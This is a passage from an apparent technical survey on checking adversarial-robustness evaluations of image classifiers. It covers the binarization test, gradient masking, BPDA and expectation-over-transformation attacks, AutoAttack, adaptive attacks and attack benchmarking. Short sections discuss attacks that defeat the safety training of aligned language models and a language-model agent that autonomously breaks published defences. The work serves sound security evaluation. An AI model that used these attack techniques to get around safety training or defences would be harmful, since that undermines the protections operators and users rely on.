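| SoundnessBench (planted errors) | about 12,000 | at least 45 | 0 | not entered |

In the first three rows, at least one tool settled every problem, so the number of errors is exact. Sampling found more errors than PGD on problems with five inputs and far fewer on problems with thirty, which fits the pattern for rotations and pixels. The number of inputs may not be the only reason for this difference, because SobolBox had 116 seconds for each aircraft problem and only 20 for each sentence. The aircraft problems also concern safety rules for a controller rather than altered images.

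PGD's perfect score on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark's designers deliberately kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, so they must already have found those examples. If they found them with an attack, the test favours attacks. The best tool also left 40 of the 200 problems unsettled, and some of those could have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

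The last row shows the opposite extreme, *SoundnessBench* (2024), which hides errors where PGD and AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, do not find them. It is meant to test solvers, since a solver that "proves" robustness where an error was planted has a bug. The original study exposed bugs in three well-known solvers, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 errors on a version of the benchmark proposed by its own developers. Another tool that searches with PGD found 14, so even here the result depends on how an evaluator sets up the gradient attack.

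Exact answers are only as reliable as the solver, and a claim that no error exists is much harder to check than a reported error. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Results on the transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT's proofs are right, because the designers had removed images on which PGD found errors with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that others can check.

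### Planting an error with the binarization test

Most defended networks are too large for an exact solver. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), describes a way to test an attack on the defended network itself, after modifying the network slightly to guarantee an error near every image. They call it the binarization test because the modified network has only two classes. It works as follows for each test image $x$.

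1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation set and one or more points on its boundary, at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $x$.
2. Run all these points and $x$ through every layer of the network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer to label $x$ and the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its scores have the same range as the original network's.
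5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the modified network, starting from $x$.
6. Give random search about as many queries as the attack used, to see how hard the problem is.

The modified network labels $x$ as 0 and every boundary point as 1, so each boundary point is an adversarial example that the attack could find. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The test changes only the last layer, so any gradient masking caused by the earlier layers remains.

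Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 defences published as robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes. The original evaluations of 11 failed the test. Researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

In one of these two cases, the original attack found the planted error on only 4% of images because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the detection rate to 100%. The repaired attack also cut the defended network's accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

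The other defence added a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker must both fool the classifier and avoid detection. Zimmermann and colleagues ran two versions of the test for this kind of defence. The regular version plants an error that the detector accepts, while the inverted version plants one that the detector rejects and the attack has to find. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

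### What a pass does not prove

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In the first, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the network already misclassified an image, the attack could therefore correct the mistake. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified network always classifies the unaltered image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same.

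In the second, the test was too easy. Random search alone found the planted error on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the problem harder. If 100 random draws succeed 75% of the time and errors fill the same share of the perturbation set for every image, the worst-of-$k$ formula gives a share of about 1.4%. The errors of a real network under small pixel changes usually fill a far smaller share, so finding the planted ones is weak evidence that an attack can find real ones.

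Evaluators can make the test harder by using more inner points, fewer boundary points, or a dividing line closer to the boundary points. On one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that left the original network with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. As they moved the dividing line, the success rates of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest stayed at 100%. An easy enough test would not have distinguished the three attacks.

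One recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and ease it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then check that random search does much worse. This keeps a good attack from failing just because the test is unreasonably hard, but it also lets the evaluator choose a setting at which the attack passes. Readers therefore need to see random search's success rate alongside the score.

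Failing the test is also inconclusive, because an attack can miss many errors and still find enough to refute a robustness claim. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted.

Even a suitably hard test checks only whether the attack can find errors of the planted kind. The original last layer may separate its classes in a more complicated way, with errors that gradient ascent can reach only by crossing a dip in the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

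### Exhaustive search on text

Text is made of separate symbols, so a limit on the number of substitutions gives a finite perturbation set. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, allowing at most two substitutions gives 19,201 versions, including the original, and a computer can try them all. Allowing at most three gives about 1.16 million, and setting no limit gives about $7 \times 10^{20}$. Exhaustive search can therefore find the true worst case for short texts with few substitutions, but longer texts need a method that takes less computation.

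A common choice is greedy search, which makes the single most damaging substitution, keeps it, and then looks for the next. For three substitutions it needs at most 570 queries instead of over a million. However, it can miss substitutions that do little damage separately but a lot together. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and two substitutions are allowed. Substitution A lowers the margin by 0.3, while B and C each lower it by 0.2 alone but by 1.2 together. If A's effect adds to the others', greedy search chooses A first and ends with a margin of 0.5. Exhaustive search also tries B with C, which lowers the margin to -0.2, and so finds the error.

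A proof can sometimes replace the enumeration. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) calculates, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on the value of every unit in the network that hold for all the allowed substitutions. It compares the lower limit on the correct class's score with the upper limits on the other classes' scores. This takes only two passes through the network, however many combinations there are.

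The sentence problems in the 2026 competition have exact answers for a different text setting. Their designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A small network had to give the right label everywhere in the box. The solvers settled all 1,080 problems, and PGD found all 662 errors. However, most points in such a box correspond to no sentence that anyone wrote, and PGD can move freely among them. An attacker who has to submit actual words must search over discrete symbols, where a gradient gives only a rough indication of which substitution to try. PGD's perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well gradient attacks work on real text.

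Test problems with known answers matter for language models too. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examines whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way on inputs designed to defeat the training. The paper notes that some alignment researchers think aligned models are necessary to prevent an existential risk, in which case even one successful attack could be devastating. On that view, a failed attack is reassuring only if someone has shown that the attack rarely misses harmful inputs that exist.

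Evaluators can check whether an attack misses solutions by testing it on problems they have already solved. They search a small set of inputs exhaustively until they find one that produces a chosen output, then have the attack look for an input that produces the same output. A solution is sure to exist, so if the attack finds none, it has missed one. The test set leaves out the model's rarest failures because it can only include those that brute force can find.

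### Carrying a detection rate over to another network

Using an attack's detection rate on a small network to correct its result on a large one assumes that the rate is the same on both. If an attack finds 90% of errors on the small network, where the answer is known, and finds errors on 18% of the images that the large network normally gets right, the true figure under this assumption would be 20%.

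The networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly can be used to test this reasoning. On the convolutional network with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD had a detection rate of 89%. Applying that rate to the network with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ predicts a worst-case error of 40.8%, but the true figure is 48.98%. The correction recovers less than a fifth of the error that PGD missed, even though both networks have the same architecture and type of training. Applying the rate to a network a thousand times larger would be riskier still.

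Solved problems also tend to be the easier ones. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the attack on the standard network found errors at an average distance of 0.042 from the original image for the 38 problems that Reluplex finished, and about 0.078 for the other 52. The gap between the attack's distance and the exact answer is known only for the first group, so these results don't show whether it is the same for the second.

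The inference fails completely if the real network has a feature that blocks the attack and the test network lacks it. For example, PGD can find nearly every error on ordinary networks but none of those hidden in SoundnessBench. Gradient masking in a defended network can have the same effect. The binarization test reduces this risk because it reuses most of the defended network, unlike a test on a separate small network. Changing the perturbation set can undermine the inference just as badly, as the results for rotations show.

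Poor results on these tests generalize more reliably than good ones. If an attack misses errors known to exist in a close copy of the defended network, its failure to find errors in the defended network is weak evidence of robustness, whatever the reason for the misses. A good result supports a robustness claim only to the extent that the known errors resemble the unknown ones in their distance from the unperturbed input, the share of the perturbation set they fill, and how easily gradients lead to them. An evaluator can measure these properties for the known errors but not for the unknown ones.

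## When an attack is good enough to support a robustness claim

An attack is good enough to support a robustness claim if no stronger feasible attack would change the claim. An attack is feasible if it stays within the threat model and someone could actually run it.

Whether an attack is adequate depends on the claim it is used to support. When Yang and colleagues replaced their 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 68.14% to 65.69%. The coarser grid was therefore inadequate for a claim that worst-case accuracy is at least 67%. It may well be adequate for a claim of at least 60%, since a stronger attack would have to find errors on almost another 6% of the images to refute that claim.

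Let $g$ be the number of percentage points by which an attack overstates worst-case accuracy, which is the gap that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. If accuracy under attack is $a$, the claim that worst-case accuracy is at least $c$ holds only if $g \le a - c$. The claim that network A is more robust than network B holds only if

$$a_A - a_B > g_A - g_B$$

Gradient ascent on rotations and shifts put the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy 29 points above the pixel-trained network's. This ranking was wrong because, relative to grid search, gradient ascent overstated the standard network's accuracy by 33 points more than the pixel-trained network's. Under grid search, the standard network was about 4 points behind.

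A claim that a network is fragile doesn't depend on $g$, because the errors an attack has found remain errors whatever a stronger attack finds.

Evaluators rarely know $g$, because finding it requires the exact worst-case accuracy. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking an easier question, which is whether the attack would find the model's errors if it had any. Sometimes the design of a defence shows that the attack would not, as when the attack follows gradients and the defence has no usable ones. Evidence that the attack would find errors is indirect. It is stronger if very different attacks fail on the same images, if extra computation finds nothing new, if the attack passes the binarization test, or if skilled people who know the defence have tried to break it and failed.

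### Gradient masking

Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly with a margin of 10, and we multiply all its scores by 20. The order of the scores stays the same for every input, so the network makes exactly the same errors. But the margin is now 200, and with two competing classes the slope of the cross-entropy loss is about $10^{-87}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

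In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, but its errors remain. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They call the result obfuscated gradients and describe three forms.

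Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. A ten-level code turns 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change the code, so the derivative is zero, but raising it to 0.71 does. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real code but computed the gradient as if the code rose smoothly, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). With pixel changes of up to 0.031, or about 8/255, the attack originally used to test the defence left 50% accuracy, and theirs left 0%.

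Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture. A gradient computed for one choice may be no help against the next. The attacker can instead average over many random choices $t$, because

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

One defence resized and padded each picture at random. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by averaging the gradient over these random changes, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

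Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the picture through a long series of computations. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so a hundred derivatives of 0.5 give a gradient of about $10^{-30}$. PixelDefend has this problem because it adjusts each picture step by step to look more like the training data before classifying it. When the attack used BPDA in place of the true gradient, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

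Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They count six of these as completely broken, with 0% to 9% accuracy left under attack, and one as partly broken, with 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% when the attack could change each pixel by about half as much.

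### The standard checks

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues include them in a longer checklist for evaluators. Each check compares two results, one of which should show at least as many errors as the other. If it shows fewer, at least one attack is missing errors.

An attack with many gradient steps should find more errors than an attack with one, because it can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck at a low peak in the loss, or its steps are too large.

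With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with one that the network classifies as a cat. This works against any network that doesn't give every image the same label, so an attack that leaves 20% accuracy must have missed errors.

Raising the perturbation limit should never raise accuracy, because every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. If an attack leaves 40% accuracy at 4/255 and 45% at 8/255, the run at 8/255 missed errors on at least 5% of the images. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the limit and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero.

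A larger attack budget should not raise accuracy either. If doubling the number of gradient steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the attack had not converged. At 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. But an attack can also stop improving before it finds the worst case. In the experiments in *Reliable evaluation*, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss than an improved version reached, at every step size tested. Doubling the number of steps might not have revealed that a stronger attack was possible.

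Finally, attacks that don't use the model's gradients should not beat white-box attacks. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding failed this check. Its accuracy was 80% under its developers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made with a different network. BPDA later cut its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

A common query-only attack for this check is SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It draws random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, moves the picture a small distance $\delta$ along each one in both directions, and averages the changes in the margin $m$:

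$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + \delta v_i) - m(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

SPSA then moves the picture in the direction that lowers the margin. Because $\delta$ is not infinitely small, SPSA can detect changes beyond a flat step like those in thermometer encoding. Uesato and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of an ImageNet defence based on JPEG compression from 15% to 0%.

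Evaluators should make this comparison image by image. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. Most images ended with nearly the same margin under both attacks. This is good evidence against masking, but it doesn't rule out errors that both attacks miss.

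A network can also be partly robust and partly mask its gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests this explanation when accuracy is high under white-box attacks and moderate under query-only attacks.

An attack can pass every check and still be inadequate. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat five of these signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise. Carlini and colleagues note that query-only attacks also tend to fail on randomised models. PGD may therefore beat SPSA on such a model only because SPSA performs even worse. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of it.

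### Two reasons why random search can beat gradients

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and send queries, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best query-only attack. But the last check compares two particular attacks, and a gradient attack can do worse than random search for reasons unrelated to gradient masking.

With rotations and shifts, ten random draws beat gradient ascent even on ordinary networks with no defence. The many low peaks in the loss over angle and shift are a more likely cause than gradient masking. Masking could explain the result only if ordinary training masked gradients, but ordinary networks have pixel gradients useful enough for PGD to fool them on nearly every image with small pixel changes.

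Random search can beat a gradient attack because a defence has spoiled gradients that would otherwise lead to errors, or because gradient ascent searches the perturbation set poorly on any network. To tell which, the evaluator can run both attacks on an undefended version of the same network, with the same perturbation set and settings.

| Undefended network | Defended network | Likely explanation |
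|---|---|---|
| Gradients win | Gradients win | No sign of masking |
| Gradients win | Random search wins | The defence masks gradients |
| Random search wins | Random search wins | The perturbation set or the attack's settings |

Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking an undefended version of the model to confirm that the attack works. Rotations and shifts fall in the last row, where random search beats gradient attacks whether or not the defence masks its gradients, so its success there is not evidence of masking. To test for masking, the evaluator can attack the same defended network with small pixel changes, where gradient attacks normally do better. If SPSA beats PGD in that test, the defence masks its pixel gradients. It probably masks the gradient of the angle too, because the chain rule computes that gradient from the pixel gradients.

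An attacker facing a masked network needs better gradients, from BPDA or from averaging over random choices. For rotations on an ordinary network, the gradients may already be accurate, and the attacker needs a search that covers more of the set of rotations. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking cannot affect a brute-force search over rotations, so an evaluator can use one to measure robustness without knowing why the gradient attack failed.

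For small pixel changes, independent random sampling is so weak that it should almost never find an error that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 points. If any of them is an error that PGD missed, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack is failing. If none is an error, the worst-of-$k$ formula shows, at 95% confidence, only that errors fill less than about 0.003% of the set, and gradient attacks routinely find errors much rarer than that.

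### AutoAttack

Many evaluations go wrong because the evaluator picks unsuitable settings. *Reliable evaluation* introduced AutoAttack, which removes that choice by combining four attacks with settings fixed in advance.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run for 100 steps. It begins with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It therefore searches widely at first, then narrows the search, and avoids two weaknesses of the fixed-step ascent on rotations.

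The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{f_y - \max_{j \neq y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a picture of a dog with scores of 4.1 for dog, 3.6 for cat and 0.2 for fox, the loss is $-0.5/3.9 \approx -0.13$. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves the loss unchanged, so this kind of masking no longer works. AutoAttack uses a version that pushes the picture towards nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

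For each of those nine classes, the third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model put the picture in that class, instead of raising a loss within fixed limits.

The fourth is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes its procedure.

1. Choose the side length of a square, which shrinks as the search goes on.
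2. Change the colours inside a square of that size at a random place in the picture, using as much of the perturbation limit as possible.
3. Keep the change if it makes the loss more damaging, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the queries run out. AutoAttack allows 5,000.

Square Attack is random, but unlike a worst-of-$k$ adversary, it builds on its earlier successes. At each step it only needs to find a patch that brings the model slightly closer to an error, rather than guess all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. It sometimes outperformed white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*). A narrow win for Square Attack over a gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of gradient masking than a win for independent random draws.

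*Reliable evaluation* tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. The original evaluators had often followed published guidelines, so a standard test catches mistakes that the guidelines do not prevent.

The AutoAttack paper recommends the attack as a minimum test rather than a final one. This is sensible because three of its four component attacks depend on gradients and the fourth stops after 5,000 queries, while Carlini and colleagues consider 100,000 not unusual for a query-only attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Across the losses tested, the models where Auto-PGD lost were mainly ones with masked gradients, on which an extreme fixed step size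 worked better.

Developers can also adjust a defence, intentionally or not, until a fixed test fails to break it. SoundnessBench shows that AutoAttack can miss errors in networks, although those errors were hidden deliberately.

### Adaptive attacks and broken attacks

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of a specific defence. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must design it after the defence is complete. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, much as they would need new test data after tuning a model on the old data.

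A detector studied by Uesato and colleagues shows what adapting involves. It used a model of ordinary images to flag pictures that looked improbable, and it caught 99.7% of PGD's adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of normal pictures. PGD had tried only to fool the classifier. Uesato and colleagues gave it a second goal, minimising

$$m(x) + \lambda\, \ell(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ measures how improbable the picture looks to the detector and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the goals. The detector then caught 0% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. More steps or restarts would not have fixed the original attack, because it was solving the wrong problem.

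Developers can also try to adapt an attack to their defence and still miss its weak point. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have broken all 13. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence requires careful tuning. To judge a robustness claim, readers therefore need to know what the attacker changed and why that should have worked, not just that the paper calls the attack "adaptive".

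*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates two causes of failed attacks: problems in the loss landscape, such as obfuscated gradients, and problems in how the attack searches it. One indicator checks whether an attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the network classifies correctly. The PGD implementations in four widely used libraries had this flaw at the time.

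AutoAttack has a related problem when evaluators make adversarial examples on one network and test them on another. If the attack fails on the first network, it returns the unaltered image. The second network is then tested without an attack, and its correct answer looks like robustness. An altered image that narrowly failed on the first network might have fooled the second.

### A 2026 claim about reinforcement learning

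In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning (RL). The network guessed a label and received a reward when it was right, and half of its guesses during training were random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with standard training had 5.00% accuracy under PGD, while the RL-trained one had 55.77%. The RL-trained network's accuracy on unaltered images was 88.50%, about two points lower than the standard network's.

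Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are still there and that RL makes them harder to find with gradients, but they present this as a useful layer of defence. The standard checks show that little of the 55.77% is robustness.

Adversarial examples made on the standard network cut the RL-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, even though they were made without access to its gradients. A white-box attack left its accuracy 47 points higher, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

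The attack was also weak on undefended networks. A ResNet-18 with standard training kept 46.08% accuracy under the same PGD attack, and a pre-trained one kept 67.61%. Adversarial training lowered the 46.08% to 28.47%, which is hard to explain unless the attack missed many errors on the undefended network. Zou and colleagues instead attribute the undefended networks' accuracy under attack to the architecture.

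They also ran PGD with both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, which allows a more direct comparison. Changing all 3,072 values in a picture by 16/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of $\sqrt{3072} \times 16/255 \approx 3.48$. The $\ell_\infty$ set with a limit of 16/255 therefore lies inside the $\ell_2$ set with a limit of 3.5, so any error in the first is also an error in the second. Each row below pairs an $\ell_2$ set with an $\ell_\infty$ set inside it.

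| $\ell_2$ limit | Standard, $\ell_2$ PGD | RL, $\ell_2$ PGD | $\ell_\infty$ limit | Standard, $\ell_\infty$ PGD | RL, $\ell_\infty$ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.86% | 71.17% | 2/255 | 72.98% | 71.88% |
| 1.0 | 25.37% | 70.11% | 4/255 | 47.93% | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% | 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% | 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |

If both sets of results come from the same trained networks, the RL-trained network's worst-case accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, so $\ell_2$ PGD overstated it by at least 61 points. The 4.18% upper bound also holds at a limit of 7.0, where the headline figure is 55.77%. PGD was also a poor attack on the standard network, though far less so, overstating accuracy by at least 14 points at a limit of 3.5.

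The results of one check showed no sign of a problem, as accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD fell steadily when the perturbation limit grew. Zou and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but they stopped at a limit of 7.0, when accuracy was still far from zero.

Zou and colleagues explain the result by showing that the RL-trained network has small gradients that keep changing direction. During the attack, successive gradients even pointed in somewhat opposing directions. That can happen when an attack steps back and forth across a peak, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying smaller steps if the loss doesn't improve steadily. Small gradients don't shorten the steps of $\ell_2$ PGD, because it rescales every gradient to the same length. Zou and colleagues also prove limits on how far PGD can raise the loss, but those limits apply only to the path the attack takes, and a different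 attack can reach other points in the set.

A software flaw might explain part of the overstatement. Zou and colleagues used PGD from CleverHans, one of the four libraries in which *Indicators of Attack Failure* found that PGD could discard successful examples. If their version still had the flaw, PGD may have found successful examples for some of the surviving images and then discarded them.

AutoAttack almost removed the RL-trained network's advantage, reducing its accuracy to 11.96%, compared with 11.6% for the standard network. Zou and colleagues don't state which norm they used for these runs, so the figures may not be directly comparable with the $\ell_2$ results.

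The evidence is better for networks that combine RL with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, it led by only about one point, and its accuracy on unaltered images was almost seven points lower. Both kinds of network trained against single-step attacks with a limit of only 3/255, so the comparison does not show whether RL would improve on stronger adversarial training.

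The combined network also still masks its gradients, since its accuracy was 48.63% under $\ell_2$ PGD run on its own gradients but 22.56% on examples made with the adversarially trained network. AutoAttack may be missing errors too, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for RL-trained models could find further weaknesses. The 13-point lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore provisional, but the checks are enough to reject the 55.77% figure for RL alone.

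### Automating the evaluation

Few papers set out to re-evaluate earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one for every ten that proposed new defences. The work is also slow. They report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than attacking them.

Language models may be able to do some of the work of attacking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a language model acting on its own could break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent broke 75% of defences written like homework exercises but only 13% of those in code from real research projects. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% and 21%, so success on the exercises did not show which model would do better on real defences. These results date from March 2025 and are not a guide to what newer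 models can do.

An agent has broken some real defences without human help, which counts against the strictest reading of the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A successful automated attack is as conclusive as a human one, but a failed one is much less informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a defence is breakable, and an agent breaks 21% of breakable defences. If the agent fails, that chance falls only to 88%. An agent that broke 95% of breakable defences would lower it to 31%, which would be real evidence of robustness, provided the new defence resembled the ones used to measure the agent.

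## Comparing attackers at equal cost, from image classifiers to language models

One attack may find more errors than another because it searches better or because it uses more computation. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator has to measure how much computation each attack uses. Engstrom and colleagues did not report this for their rotation attacks in a common unit, but they described the attacks in enough detail for a reader to calculate it.

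### The rotation attacks in forward passes

A forward pass runs the network once on one picture, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. For each picture, the worst-of-10 adversary needs 10 forward passes and the grid needs 775. Gradient ascent takes 200 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 400 passes. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so gradient ascent takes about as much computation as 600 forward passes.

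| Attack on the standard CIFAR-10 network | Cost per picture, in forward passes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 1 | 60.93% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 20.13% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 400 to 600 | 62.69% |
| Grid | 775 | 2.80% |

The way backward passes are counted also affects the estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that worst-of-10 training takes six times as much computation as standard training. Their figure comes from using ten forward passes and one backward pass per training example instead of one of each. If both kinds of pass count the same, that is 11 passes instead of 2, or 5.5 times as many. If a backward pass counts double, the factor is 4.

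Gradient ascent used 40 to 60 times as much compute as ten random draws and found far fewer errors, so a lack of compute can't explain its poor result. The grid's lead over the ten random draws is harder to interpret because the grid made 77 times as many queries. Engstrom and colleagues did not try a matching 775 random draws, so their results don't show how much of that lead comes from spacing the points evenly.

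These figures are also maximums, because an attack can stop at the first error. If 40% of transformations fool the network on some picture, random draws need 2.5 tries on average. On a picture that the network always gets right, the attack uses its whole budget. The average compute therefore rises with the robustness of the model, which makes attacks hard to compare across models unless the evaluator also reports the maximum.

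### Accuracy as a curve

A single accuracy figure describes an attack at one budget, and the ranking of two attacks can change at another. For example, two attacks might target a model that classifies 100 unaltered pictures correctly. Each try of the first attack has a 1% chance of fooling the model, whichever picture it targets. The second attack always fools the model on one particular picture and never on the other 99. After one try per picture, both leave an expected accuracy of 99%. After 100 tries per picture, the first leaves about 37% and the second still leaves 99%.

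A curve of accuracy against budget shows this difference. It also shows whether accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped, in which case the attack would probably have found more errors with a larger budget. A reader concerned with a particular attacker, such as one whose account the provider will block after 50 queries, can find the accuracy at that attacker's budget.

The curve usually requires no extra runs. If the evaluator records which query first fooled the model on each image, one run gives the accuracy at every smaller budget. This doesn't work for attacks whose steps depend on the total budget. Auto-PGD, for example, sets its step sizes based on the total number of steps, so the first half of a 100-step run differs from a 50-step run.

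Compute budgets can differ widely even within a standard test. In AutoAttack, Square Attack may use 5,000 forward passes, while the first run of Auto-PGD uses 100 steps, which take as much compute as 200 to 300 forward passes. If Square Attack finds an error that this run missed, the reason may be gradient masking or Square Attack's budget, which is about 20 times as large.

### AttackBench

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared gradient attacks on image classifiers under a common limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original developers' code. Their software sits between the attack and the model, counts every pass, and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the best altered picture found, even if the attack would have discarded it.

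They rank the attacks by a measure called optimality. For each attack, they plot accuracy under attack against the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ and calculate the area under the curve. A stronger attack fools the model with smaller changes, so its curve falls sooner and the area is smaller. For comparison, they construct an ideal attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. With $\rho$ for the accuracy on unaltered pictures, $\varepsilon_0$ for the limit at which the ideal attack's curve reaches zero, $A$ for the area under the attack's curve and $A^*$ for the area under the ideal one,

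$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on unaltered pictures and the ideal attack reduces this to zero at $\varepsilon_0 = 10$. An attack that never succeeds within this limit has an area of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and an optimality of 0. If the ideal attack has an area of 3, an attack with an area of 3.6 has an optimality of $(9 - 3.6)/(9 - 3) = 5.4/6 = 90\%$. Cinà and colleagues average this score over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models.

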